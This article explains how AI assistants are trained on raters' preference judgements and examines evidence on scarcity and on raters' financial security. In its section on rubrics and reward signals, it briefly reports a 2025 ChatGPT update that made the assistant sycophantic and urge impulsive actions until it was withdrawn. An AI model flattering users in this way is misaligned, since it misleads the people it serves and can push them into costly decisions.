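# How well AI assistants trained on raters' judgements serve people short of money, time or attention

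## How do other people's judgements shape the advice an assistant gives?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots that answer questions and give advice. Companies build them from large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word, and then adjust their behaviour using judgements about which answers are better. For the early assistants, companies paid people, called raters, to make most of these judgements, but AI models now make a growing share. If raters live more securely than many users, their idea of a good answer may suit some users better than others.

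Suppose a user writes, "I have $500 left over this month. Should I put it into savings?" The best answer depends on facts that the question leaves out. For a household with steady pay and no debts, yes is a good answer, in line with the usual advice to keep a few months' expenses in reserve. But perhaps the user owes $500 on a credit card at 25 per cent interest and is behind on the electricity bill. Over a year, $500 earns about $20 in a savings account at 4 per cent, while the card debt costs about $125 in interest. The user may also receive a benefit with a resource limit, which means the household loses its entitlement if its savings exceed a set amount. Paying what is overdue and checking the limit before saving is probably better advice here. Saving can still help poor households, since a small cash reserve can spare them from borrowing again when the car breaks down.

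### From a comparison to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training sequence. Developers first train a model to predict text across a vast collection of documents, then train it on answers written by experts or by a stronger AI. They then use preference comparisons, in which raters judge which of two answers to the same question is better. The paper's example is a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer apologises politely and offers a new deadline, while the rejected one tells the student to say they are busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. Most people would probably make the same choice, but it depends on a norm about how to deal with institutions, and raters apply such norms as well as their knowledge of facts.

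*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents behind six families of models, shows that companies have collected comparisons in different ways. For an early OpenAI system, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each question, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Anthropic's early raters talked with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn, and the company published about 160,000 of these comparisons. Meta gathered about 1.4 million for Llama 2. Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, while OpenAI screened potential raters partly on whether they agreed with its own researchers.

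No company can keep a rater at hand for every answer, so developers fit a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. The usual basis for the fit is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The terms r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which raises 2.718… to the power in the brackets. When the scores are equal, P is one half. A lead of 1 for answer A raises P to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95 per cent. P depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both does not change it. To fit the model, developers adjust its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

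The formula assumes that all raters share one underlying score for each answer and that their disagreements are random noise around it. Zeng and colleagues derive it by supposing that each judge perceives an answer's score plus some random error and picks whichever answer then looks better. The formula follows exactly if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve. Suppose 70 raters out of 100 prefer "put it into savings" and 30 prefer "pay off the card". The best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85, whether the thirty were careless or were the only ones who had ever been in debt. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes more generally that people may give contradictory feedback on the same answer and that a single function may fail to capture the variety.

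In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal solution that Zeng and colleagues give, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the gap of 0.85 means that with β at 1 the assistant recommends savings 70 per cent of the time, as the raters did. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to nearly 5,000 to one. These settings are only illustrations and real training stops short of the ideal, but a majority view among raters can still become practically the only answer that users see.

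The assistant can still learn to give different people different answers, because the score depends on the question as well as the answer. If the user mentions the card debt, raters can choose differently and the reward model can learn the difference. Some developers now train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same reasoning applies to this method, called direct preference optimisation.

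### Rubrics, company guidelines and AI judges

By 2025 a rater's choice was only one of several influences on an assistant's advice. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI combines many reward signals, each with its own weight, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with company guidelines and popular with users. An update on 25 April 2025, which added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, made the assistant noticeably more eager to please, to the point of urging impulsive actions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the assistant was slightly off, but small trials with users looked good and the company went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and other changes made at the same time had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in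 check.

The episode is decent evidence that changing whose judgement counts can change the advice, although OpenAI altered several things at once. It is also a reason to be wary of an obvious remedy, letting users judge the advice, because people tend to press a thumbs-up button just after reading it, well before they find out how it worked.

Developers have also increasingly used rubrics, written lists of criteria against which a judge grades an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace this move from overall verdicts to explicit criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference comparison combines every consideration into one choice, whereas a judge with a rubric can check one criterion at a time. The total score is usually a weighted sum, which Shan and Shao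 (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write as each criterion's score times its weight, added together.

A rubric for the savings question might give three points for recommending an emergency fund, two for a clear explanation and two for asking about debts. An answer that recommends a fund and explains it clearly but never mentions debt gets five points out of seven. If the person who wrote the rubric did not think of debt, the same answer gets five out of five.

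Rubrics can work well. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them to train models in medicine and science. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, their best version scored up to a relative 31 per cent higher than models trained on an AI's overall ratings. Experts write some rubrics by hand, and Chen and colleagues describe others that draw on professional standards, including financial guidelines. But omissions like the one in the savings example are common. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers at Meta, reports that rubrics often leave out relevant criteria and sometimes reward the less preferred answer. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace some of the gaps to software that generates criteria from the viewpoint of a single generic evaluator. They got better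 results by drawing criteria from several roles.

The grader is often also a language model, called an AI judge, which grades answers in place of a human rater. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped conventional reward models for tasks without checkable answers. Its model now grades answers against rubrics itself, and the company needs only a small set of human annotations.

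Much of this grading follows company guidelines. OpenAI trains its models towards the principles in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how they should behave, and acknowledges there that its products do not yet fully match it. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, uses a comparable document, the constitution, to rank possible responses for training later versions. But people still do some of the rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers the company engages through outside platforms.

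Outsiders can't easily tell how much raters' judgements now influence training. Chalkidis found that companies disclosed less with each generation of models, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 reports didn't make clear whether or how the companies used human-collected data. Even if raters play a smaller role, training still depends on human judgement, because people write the guidelines and choose the rubrics or the AI that generates them. Many of these people are employees of AI companies, who probably live more securely than crowd workers paid by the task.

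### Scarcity and the chain of claims

Scarcity means having less of something than one needs. A household short of money may have rent due on Monday but no wages until Friday. A parent with two jobs may not have an hour to spend on hold to a benefits office. Someone caring for a sick relative may have the hour but lack the attention to work through a long answer and find the one step that matters. These shortages often occur together, but a rich surgeon can also be short of time. Psychologists have also studied whether scarcity itself changes how people make decisions, by reducing their mental capacity or fixing their attention on the most pressing need.

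The harm bad advice does depends largely on the user's slack, the spare money or time that absorbs a mistake or a shock. If an assistant's suggestion leads to an unexpected $200 charge, a household with savings will be annoyed but can pay it, while one without savings may miss the rent and then owe a late fee as well.

The worry about raters can now be put as a chain of four claims:

1. Raters live more securely than many of the people who use assistants.
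2. That security changes which answers they prefer.
3. Their preferences survive training and shape the assistant's answers.
4. The resulting advice fails people who have little slack.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Surveys of raters' incomes and savings can help establish whether raters are financially secure. This is not obvious, because much rating is piecework and journalists have traced a good deal of it to poorer countries. To learn whether security affects judgement, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to secure and insecure raters. Testing whether the effect survives training would require comparing assistants trained on the two groups' choices, and testing the claim about harm would require checking the advice against the circumstances of real households. Good evidence for one claim does little to support the others. If each of the four claims independently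 has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 per cent.

Advice can also fail poor households when the chain is broken, and there are two rival explanations. One is that the rater lacks information about the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", and a rater who sees only the text of the question has the same problem. Given only the question about $500, a rater who has lived on benefits for years could approve the savings answer as readily as a banker would.

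The other explanation is that the model lacks knowledge of the rules. An assistant may take into account that the user receives a benefit and still give the wrong resource limit, or apply one state's limit in another. A judge who does not know the limit will miss the error, however sympathetic he or she is to the user.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so trying the remedies can help tell the explanations apart. If the savings answer improves once the judge reads a description of the household, missing information was at least part of the problem. If it improves only when the model is given the text of the benefit rules, the problem was knowledge. If neither helps, but raters who have been poor choose a better answer than financially secure raters who see the same material, the rater's own position becomes the more likely cause. But a rater who once lost a benefit over a bank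 balance may know about the limit for that very reason, so swapping one group of raters for another can change what the judges know as well as how financially secure they are.

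## What do shortages of money, time and attention do to decisions?

A financially secure rater could misjudge advice for a poorer user by overestimating how much concentration the user can spare, or by underestimating what a mistake would cost them. More than a decade of experiments has not settled how much being short of money affects people's thinking, though the average effect is probably small. The extra cost of mistakes for poorer people is easier to establish, because most of it can be calculated.

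### Scarcity theory

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out scarcity theory in a 2013 book. They argue that the feeling of having too little changes how anyone thinks, whatever their character or upbringing.

Part of the theory is that worries about money use up mental capacity, or bandwidth, even while a person is doing something else. According to *Does Scarcity Tax Parents' Minds?* (Kalil and Koechlin, 2026), the book divides bandwidth into cognitive capacity, which people need to focus and solve problems, and executive control, which they need to plan and resist impulses. If the bandwidth claim is right, someone worried about the rent should do worse on a puzzle that has nothing to do with money.

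The other part, tunnelling, is the claim that people short of something handle the pressing problem with extra care and neglect whatever lies outside it. Either part could be true without the other. *Does Being Poor Lead to Poor Decisions?*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, gives the example of people so taken up with rent and groceries that they skip routine car maintenance and later face an expensive repair. If the tunnelling claim is right, people under scarcity will do better at some things and worse at others.

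### Do money worries impair thinking?

Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, tested the bandwidth claim at a shopping mall in New Jersey. They asked 101 shoppers to imagine several money problems, such as a car that needed fixing. Some read that the repair would cost $150, and others $1,500. While considering how to pay, the shoppers took two tests. In Raven's matrices, they picked the missing shape in a pattern. The other test measured self-control by requiring quick responses that often went against a first impulse.

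Richer and poorer shoppers scored about the same when the repair was cheap, but when it was expensive, the poorer shoppers scored much lower while the richer ones were unaffected. The effect was about 0.9 standard deviations, equivalent to 13 or 14 points on the usual IQ scale. The poorer shoppers were the lower-income half of a sample with a median household income of about $70,000, so most were not destitute.

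Mani and colleagues then ruled out some other explanations. The gap did not appear when they used the same numbers in problems that had nothing to do with money, so large numbers alone were not the cause. The gap remained when they paid 25 cents for each correct answer, and when shoppers finished answering the money question before starting the tests. But each experiment that found the gap had only about 100 people, or roughly 25 for each combination of income and repair cost, so its estimates are imprecise.

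The same researchers also studied 464 sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, who are paid once a year, at harvest. Before the harvest, 78 per cent had pawned belongings in the previous 15 days, compared with 4 per cent afterwards. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 matrices out of ten before the harvest and 5.45 after it, and they also became faster and more accurate on a test of self-control. The improvement was almost as large among farmers who had already finished harvesting at the first test and were only waiting for their money, so tiredness from harvest work probably doesn't explain most of it.

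Later studies have had mixed results. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) reports that similar studies found an effect in Zambia and Uganda but not in Brazil. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) tested people in the United States before and after payday and found no difference in cognitive performance, but people were more likely to choose smaller, earlier sums of money just before payday, which may be sensible when a bill is due. They may have found no difference in cognitive performance because people already count on a regular pay cheque before it arrives, so payday does little to change how short of money they feel.

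In a field study in India, Kaur and colleagues (2025) changed the timing of a much larger payment. Workers who received nearly a month's wages early made fewer attentional errors than those still waiting. This finding is more relevant to everyday decisions than most of the evidence because it concerns mistakes in paid work rather than puzzle scores.

Szecsi and colleagues combined 26 results from 14 studies, with about 30,000 participants. They included only studies in which people's real finances changed, and excluded those that asked people to imagine an expense such as a car repair. Their best estimate is that having more money improves cognitive performance by 0.06 standard deviations, or about one IQ point, with a plausible range from zero to 0.18. They call the evidence inconclusive because the data are only 1.35 times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not. Studies that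 gave people cash moderately favoured an effect and studies around payday moderately favoured no effect, but both findings changed with the method of analysis.

de Almeida, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, arrived at a much larger figure. They combined 256 results from 29 datasets and found that people under financial scarcity scored 0.43 standard deviations lower. But many of these results come from comparing poorer people with richer people, who on average have had more schooling. When de Almeida and colleagues took education into account, the difference fell to 0.15.

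That adjustment could remove too much, because poverty can itself cut schooling short, or too little, because poorer people also differ in other ways. The estimate from Szecsi and colleagues is the better guide to whether the same person would think better with more money. But it mostly concerns recent changes in people's finances, so it doesn't show what years of poverty do. De Almeida and colleagues found larger deficits where scarcity was more severe.

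### Prompts, and the feeling of not having enough

In many scarcity experiments, researchers prompt people to think about a shortage, as Mani and colleagues did at the mall, without changing anyone's finances. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies online, with samples 2.5 times the original size. Only four of the repeats produced statistically significant results, and three of those put people under a financial constraint and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision. The audit found little sign that scarcity prompts affect cognitive ability or well-being.

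The researchers corrected their audit in *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022). They withdrew one repeat because their materials had differed from the original ones, and acknowledged that two of the 20 original results had not been significant. The correction did not affect the four successful repeats. Mullainathan, Shafir and two colleagues objected to the audit in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). The audit covered only studies that could run online, so it is weak evidence about farmers before a harvest.

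In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) asked 479 adults in two rural provinces of China, all much poorer than the New Jersey shoppers, how they would cope with financial shocks, such as having to raise either 1,000 or 20,000 yuan within a week. The larger sums worried people more in both provinces. In Yunnan, where household income averaged about 28,000 yuan a year, considering the larger sums also lowered scores on Raven's matrices by 8.4 percentage points, or about one puzzle in twelve. In Shaanxi, where incomes averaged about 11,000 yuan, people who had considered the larger sums scored 60.2 per cent and the others 58.4 per cent, which is no meaningful difference.

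Zhu and colleagues suggest that people in Shaanxi may be so used to hardship that an imaginary bill makes no difference, or that poverty has already reduced their bandwidth as far as it can. The second explanation fits the scores poorly, because people in Shaanxi did almost as well as the Yunnan group that had considered the smaller sums (61.5 per cent) and better than the Yunnan group that had considered the larger sums (54.6 per cent). Lower literacy could also have made the Shaanxi results noisier. The researchers did not preregister the study, and they analysed the provinces separately, so the contrast between the provinces needs to be replicated. It is still a reason to doubt that the poorest people always show the largest effect.

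Kalil and Koechlin surveyed 1,932 parents of kindergarten children in Chicago to look for the effect in daily life. Parents who did not have enough to make ends meet at the end of the month rated their own attention about 0.3 standard deviations lower than other parents with similar incomes and backgrounds. Income had no clear link with attention once the researchers adjusted for background. They conclude that the feeling of not having enough matters more than income.

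The survey's question, however, measures a household's budget as well as its feelings. Of two families with $40,000 a year, one may have low rent and no debts, while the other spends a third of its income on debt repayments. Only the second is likely to run out of money each month. "Felt scarcity" in this survey may therefore partly measure how little slack a household has. The survey was also taken only once, during the pandemic, and relied on parents' own accounts of their attention. It cannot establish whether shortage reduces attention or whether something else, such as illness, makes it harder both to concentrate and to make ends meet.

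### Does shortage narrow attention?

The main evidence for tunnelling comes from five experiments with simple games, published by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir in 2012. In one, players fired blueberries from a slingshot at targets. "Poor" players had three shots on each level and "rich" players had 15. Some players could also borrow shots, but each extra shot took two from their total budget. Poor players aimed for longer, scored more points per shot and borrowed a much larger share of their budget. Borrowing hurt them, since poor players who could borrow did worse than those who couldn't.

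Three of the other games limited time instead of shots. Players named popular answers to survey questions with a budget of either 15 or 50 seconds per round, and again those with less borrowed more. These games are the main evidence here for the idea that busy people and poor people behave alike.

Camerer and colleagues (2018) tried the one remaining game while repeating a range of published social science experiments. In the original, people with few guesses in a word puzzle later did worse on a test of attention and self-control. Camerer and colleagues could not reproduce this. The original researchers then repeated all five experiments, with between about 880 and 1,440 people in each, and published the results in *An exercise in self-replication* (Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, 2019). The table gives averages from both rounds.

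| Measure | Poor, 2012 | Rich, 2012 | Poor, 2019 | Rich, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the attention test after the word puzzle | 45.1 | 52.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Points per shot, without borrowing | 2.31 | 1.67 | 2.42 | 1.91 |
| Share of shots borrowed | 24% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of time borrowed | 22% | 8% | 29% | 8% |

Of the 13 original analyses, nine replicated, two showed the same effect much more weakly, and two failed to replicate. The extra borrowing replicated, but the mental fatigue did not. In the repeat, the rich players rather than the poor ones did slightly worse on the attention test. The evidence for neglect was also weak. In the 2012 version, poor players who spent longer aiming later borrowed more, as if concentrating on the current level made them forget the next one, but the larger sample did not show this link.

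tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, argue that even the solid results need no change in attention to explain them. They reanalysed the blueberry data shot by shot. The first shot on a level earned an average of 2.81 points and the third only 1.80, because fewer targets remained. By the fifteenth shot, which only rich players had, the average was down to 0.69. Poor players thus had a higher average because they never took the least rewarding shots. On the first three shots, which everyone could take, they scored no better than rich players, despite their longer aiming.

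Poor players also borrowed more because they had more occasion to. Players could borrow only after using up their shots for the level, and poor players ran out on 45 per cent of levels, compared with 2 per cent for rich players. When they ran out, poor players borrowed 69 per cent of the time, while the few rich players who ran out always borrowed. In a reanalysis of two of the games with time budgets, time-poor players likewise faced the choice more often but were no more likely to borrow when they faced it.

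Because so few rich players had faced the choice, tho Pesch and colleagues ran an experiment in which everyone faced a similar choice equally often. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure against a later loss of points. Eight of the policies were worth buying and two were scams. Poor players bought an average of 4.74 of the good policies and rich players 4.92, a negligible difference. Poor players were also less likely to buy the scams. If scarcity made people neglect the future, the poor players should have bought clearly fewer of the good policies.

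The theory of tunnelling does not define which things scarcity makes people focus on, so a defender could say that insurance is one of them. The theory could explain almost any result afterwards in this way. Shah and colleagues pointed to better evidence from an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they read a restaurant menu. People with small budgets looked more at prices and less at a notice about a discount. But tho Pesch and colleagues note that people with small budgets were no less likely to ask for the discount or to report having seen it. People probably attend more closely to whatever they are short of, but there is little good evidence that this makes them miss other things that matter.

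### What a lack of slack does without any change in thinking

The blueberry game is still a fair model of one part of poverty. People with small budgets run out more often, so they face expensive loans more often and would end up with more debt even if they handled each offer as carefully as anyone else. Mani and colleagues also mention a similar explanation, that poverty may leave less room for error.

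Suppose a household with $40 left after the month's bills overlooks a $120 annual charge. This leaves it $80 short on the rent, and it has to pay a $75 late fee, so it now owes $155. The mistake has cost it $195, while a household with savings would have lost only the $120. With $40 to spare each month, it needs about four months to recover. If the landlord charges the fee again every month that some rent is overdue, the debt instead grows by $35 a month.

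A shortage of money can turn good advice into bad advice. Suppose a company takes $3 a month off the bill for customers who pay automatically. A household with savings gains $36 a year by signing up. But if a household with almost nothing in its account has one payment a year go out the day before wages arrive, and the bank charges it $40, it ends the year $4 worse off. Advice to save can also harm people who lose benefits if their savings exceed a limit.

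Whether a task is worth the time depends partly on whether doing it means losing pay. Someone with a salary and an office job can often make a phone call during working hours without losing pay. For a worker who earns $15 an hour and must take unpaid leave, three hours of forms, queues and waiting on hold cost $45. That worker would lose money by claiming a one-off $30 refund, while the office worker would still find it worthwhile. Missing an appointment may also mean starting the wait again.

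In the Chicago survey, parents with higher incomes were slightly more likely to report that they had been too busy to read to their child. But people with money can save time by paying for childcare, a taxi or an accountant, so those who lack both money and time are the most constrained.

### What this means for good advice

The bandwidth claim is a reason to give advice that demands less of the reader. An assistant could do the sums itself, put the urgent step first and offer a reminder for the rest. Zhu and colleagues make similar recommendations for places like Yunnan, including help with paperwork and automatic enrolment in basic health insurance. They put more weight on cash and vouchers for places like Shaanxi. The average effect is small, around 0.06 standard deviations, so the case for simpler advice should not rest on the idea that poor people think less well. De Almeida and colleagues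 also warn that this idea can create stigma. Simpler advice can help anyone who is tired or distracted. Kalil and Koechlin found that parents with poorer attention reported more obstacles to reading with their children at every level of income.

If tunnelling were a strong effect, an assistant should draw attention to what the user has probably overlooked. For example, if someone is $200 short on the rent and asks about a two-week loan with a $30 fee, the assistant would point out that the fee amounts to about 390 per cent a year and that repayment will come out of the next pay cheque. This is useful information, but if tho Pesch and colleagues are right, many borrowers already know the cost and have no better option, so a warning alone would not improve their situation.

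Under the material claim, the borrower needs different help. A good assistant would ask what happens if the rent is late and whether the landlord would accept part of it now. If the late fee is $75, the loan, with its $30 fee, is cheaper for someone who can repay it on time. If the borrower has to extend the loan twice, at $30 each time, the fees reach $90 and paying the rent late would have been cheaper. The right advice depends on the date and size of the next pay cheque, so a rater who rejects every loan at 390 per cent would sometimes choose the worse answer.

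The claims can also lead to conflicting advice. Automatic payment saves attention, but it is risky for someone whose account is often nearly empty. An adviser who considers only bandwidth would recommend it to the very people it could hurt. It is usually good advice for a busy person with savings, since a mistimed payment costs them nothing.

A description of a user can include material facts such as their bank balance, next payday and free hours in the week, and a judge can check an assistant's advice against each of them. There is no comparable way to describe how much mental bandwidth a particular user has left, and the experiments give little reason to guess it from income.

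## Are the people who rate assistants financially secure?

Almost nobody has published data on raters' savings, debts or free time, which would show how secure they are. Most of the available figures cover education and hourly pay. Raters are usually well educated and a few earn a great deal, but many in the United States seem to have trouble paying ordinary bills, so they are probably less secure than their degrees suggest.

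### Two surveys of American raters

Two surveys from 2025 give very different impressions of the work. The consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed 914 people on Outlier, the platform Scale AI uses to find people to write and judge answers, for Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry*. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America and organises people who work for Google's parent company and its contractors. Some of the respondents to this second survey rate search results or moderate social media, so it covers more than the rating of assistants.

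| | Outlier raters | Data workers in the union survey |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | 914, October 2025 | 160, April to July 2025 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 84% | no figure |
| Median hourly pay | no figure | $15 |
| Other paid work | 50% had a job or business, and another 25% did only other freelance work | 55% had at least one other job |
| On public assistance | no figure | 25% |

Some of the Outlier raters are surely financially comfortable. They were twice as likely as US workers in general to have a degree, and about four in ten had a master's or a doctorate. Among those who also had a job or a business, 32 per cent held senior management or leadership positions.

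But one of the report's main findings, that 94 per cent of raters have other professional or educational activities, is misleading. It counts everyone except the 6 per cent who answered "none of the above". That includes stay-at-home parents and full-time carers (10 per cent), retired people (3 per cent), and people who had only other freelance work and were looking for a job (16 per cent). Only 23 per cent had a full-time job elsewhere. Nearly half of all respondents spent at least 20 hours a week on Outlier, a lot of time for a side job.

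Oxford Economics also found that 87 per cent of respondents used the pay for "rising living costs and/or recurring costs". This is weak evidence of hardship, because rich households have recurring costs too, and 48 per cent put some of the money into savings. Respondents' answers about what they would do if they lost the work are more useful. Nearly all would look for other income, 39 per cent would cut their spending, 16 per cent would run down their savings and 13 per cent would borrow. Of those drawn to the work by its flexibility, 36 per cent valued being able to top up an unstable income.

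AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe a poorer group. Their median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. The federal poverty guideline in 2025 was $15,650 for someone living alone and $26,650 for a household of three, so this wage could barely support one person and could not support a small family. Many respondents will have had more to live on, since over half had another job and some presumably had a partner who earned a wage.

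Unpaid waiting lowers real hourly pay. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $435 for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes about $11.76 an hour.

A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer, and 22 per cent had experienced homelessness because they could not afford housing.

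AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 86 per cent of respondents worry about meeting their financial responsibilities, 63 per cent often and 26 per cent sometimes. Those shares add up to 89, and rounding cannot explain a gap of three points. The report also gives independent contractors' share of the sample as 23 per cent in one passage and 19 per cent in another. Most respondents worried about money whether the total is 86 or 89 per cent, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

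### Who answered, and who paid for the surveys

Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of Outlier raters, which is a better method than posting a link for volunteers. But it does not give a response rate, and if most of those invited did not reply, the 914 who did could differ a good deal from the rest. The survey also covered only one platform, and probably missed people who had left it because the pay was poor or the work had run out.

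Scale AI paid for the study, and Oxford Economics consulted the company on the questions. Scale AI has an interest in presenting rating as flexible work that suits busy professionals, and much of the questionnaire concerned what people liked about the work. The report's most striking omission is an hourly rate for raters, although it includes estimates of the industry's contribution to national output and tax revenue.

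The union's survey has the opposite problem. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. Someone angry about pay had a good reason to fill it in, while a lawyer who rates answers for a few hours at the weekend might never have seen it. The union also campaigns for higher pay, and in 2023 it helped Google's search raters, some of whom earned as little as $10 an hour, win a rise to $14.

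If the 160 respondents had been a random sample, the estimate that 25 per cent were on public assistance would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. But they chose whether to take part, which could distort the figure by much more. The survey is good evidence that some US raters are in real hardship, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many.

Averaging the surveys' results would be a mistake, because the surveys mostly reached different people. Many of the union's respondents worked for Telus and GlobalLogic, which supply raters to Google, and 81 per cent were employees rather than independent contractors, according to the report's table of pay. Both surveys found, however, that about half of the raters have another job or business.

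Neither survey compares raters with the people who use assistants. About one American in five is on Medicaid, so raters' reliance on public assistance was not far from the national level, even in a sample that probably exaggerates hardship. This is some evidence that raters are not financially sheltered, though it doesn't show that they are poorer than users.

### Raters who are short of time

Financially insecure raters know what an unexpected bill can do, which might help them judge advice for poor households better, but their working conditions may prevent them from using that knowledge. In the union survey, 69 per cent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those, or at least a third of the whole sample, said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A third of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on every week for lack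 of time.

Raters can also end up working unpaid when a task exceeds its time limit. One Telus rater described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. A former Outlier rater described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on something the length of an essay. This person said that on some Outlier projects, tasks expired when time ran out and raters received nothing for them.

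Suppose a rater has five minutes to judge an assistant's answer to the question about saving $500. In that time the rater can see that the answer is clear and polite, but probably can't find out whether the user's state has a resource limit for a particular benefit, or what that limit is. A rater who has lived on benefits might suspect a problem and still approve the answer, because checking would take unpaid time. The rater would then seem not to know the rules, when they had only lacked the time to check.

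Poor training makes this worse. Nearly half of the respondents said that, at least several times a week, they received tasks they had not been trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped letting its raters skip answers that required specialist knowledge they lacked, and told them to rate the parts they understood. A rater could then judge how well an answer about benefits was written without checking whether it got the rule right.

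A union collected these accounts from the workers themselves, and the accounts do not show how often rushed ratings were wrong. But they are plausible, and the workers describe being short of time, as many users are.

### What developers have disclosed

The most detailed disclosure dates from 2022, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the household incomes of the people who had rated its chatbot Sparrow. DeepMind recruited them through an online platform and accepted only native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree; 34 per cent had a postgraduate degree. Their incomes varied much more than their education, as the table shows. The table combines some of DeepMind's narrower income bands.

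| Household income | Share of Sparrow's raters |
|---|---|
| Under £20,000 | 13% |
| £20,000 to £29,999 | 15% |
| £30,000 to £39,999 | 13% |
| £40,000 to £49,999 | 15% |
| £50,000 to £69,999 | 17% |
| £70,000 to £99,999 | 10% |
| £100,000 or more | 5% |
| Rather not say | 11% |

Among those who answered, the median household income was between £40,000 and £50,000. But 28 per cent of all the raters reported a household income below £30,000, at a time when a typical full-time employee in the UK earned about £33,000. DeepMind did not report savings, debts or household size, so we can't tell whether a household on £28,000 was a single graduate with low rent or a couple with three children.

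Sparrow's raters also had limited scope to use what they knew about money. They checked answers against a set of rules, one of which prohibited financial advice but allowed general questions about investment. Even if a rater knew which overdue bill a household should pay first, they would have had to mark down an answer that gave that advice.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less about their early raters, and neither published the raters' incomes. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic mainly hired US workers from Amazon's piecework platform, Mechanical Turk, choosing the most prolific of those the platform had certified as "masters". More than 70 per cent had an undergraduate or master's degree, and about 80 per cent were 45 or younger. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Around 90 per cent had a degree,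 and three quarters were under 35. Chalkidis gives the group as 53 per cent South-East Asian and 17 per cent American, but these figures may refer to ethnicity or nationality rather than where people lived.

Chalkidis found nothing further about raters' backgrounds in OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and its successors. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in some of its data collection for the first Gemini models, but it did not list income or class. The Aya project, in which volunteers around the world wrote and rated answers in dozens of languages, was open about other matters but did not formally record its raters' socioeconomic background.

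Academic researchers do little better. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on natural language processing, the field that includes language models, published at major conferences and in a journal between 2018 and 2025. A language model extracted details of 2,667 tasks in which people had labelled, rated or written text. Its answers matched the researchers' carefully checked ones 79.9 per cent of the time, about as often as two human readers agreed with each other.

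For 90.4 per cent of the tasks, the papers described how the researchers had recruited people, but they mentioned training for only 18.7 per cent and language proficiency for 24 per cent. They often left out pay and demographic details. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output, the kind of work closest to rating an assistant, reported less than papers that used them to build a dataset. The field introduced a checklist in 2022 to encourage better reporting, but it produced no clear jump in how much papers reported.

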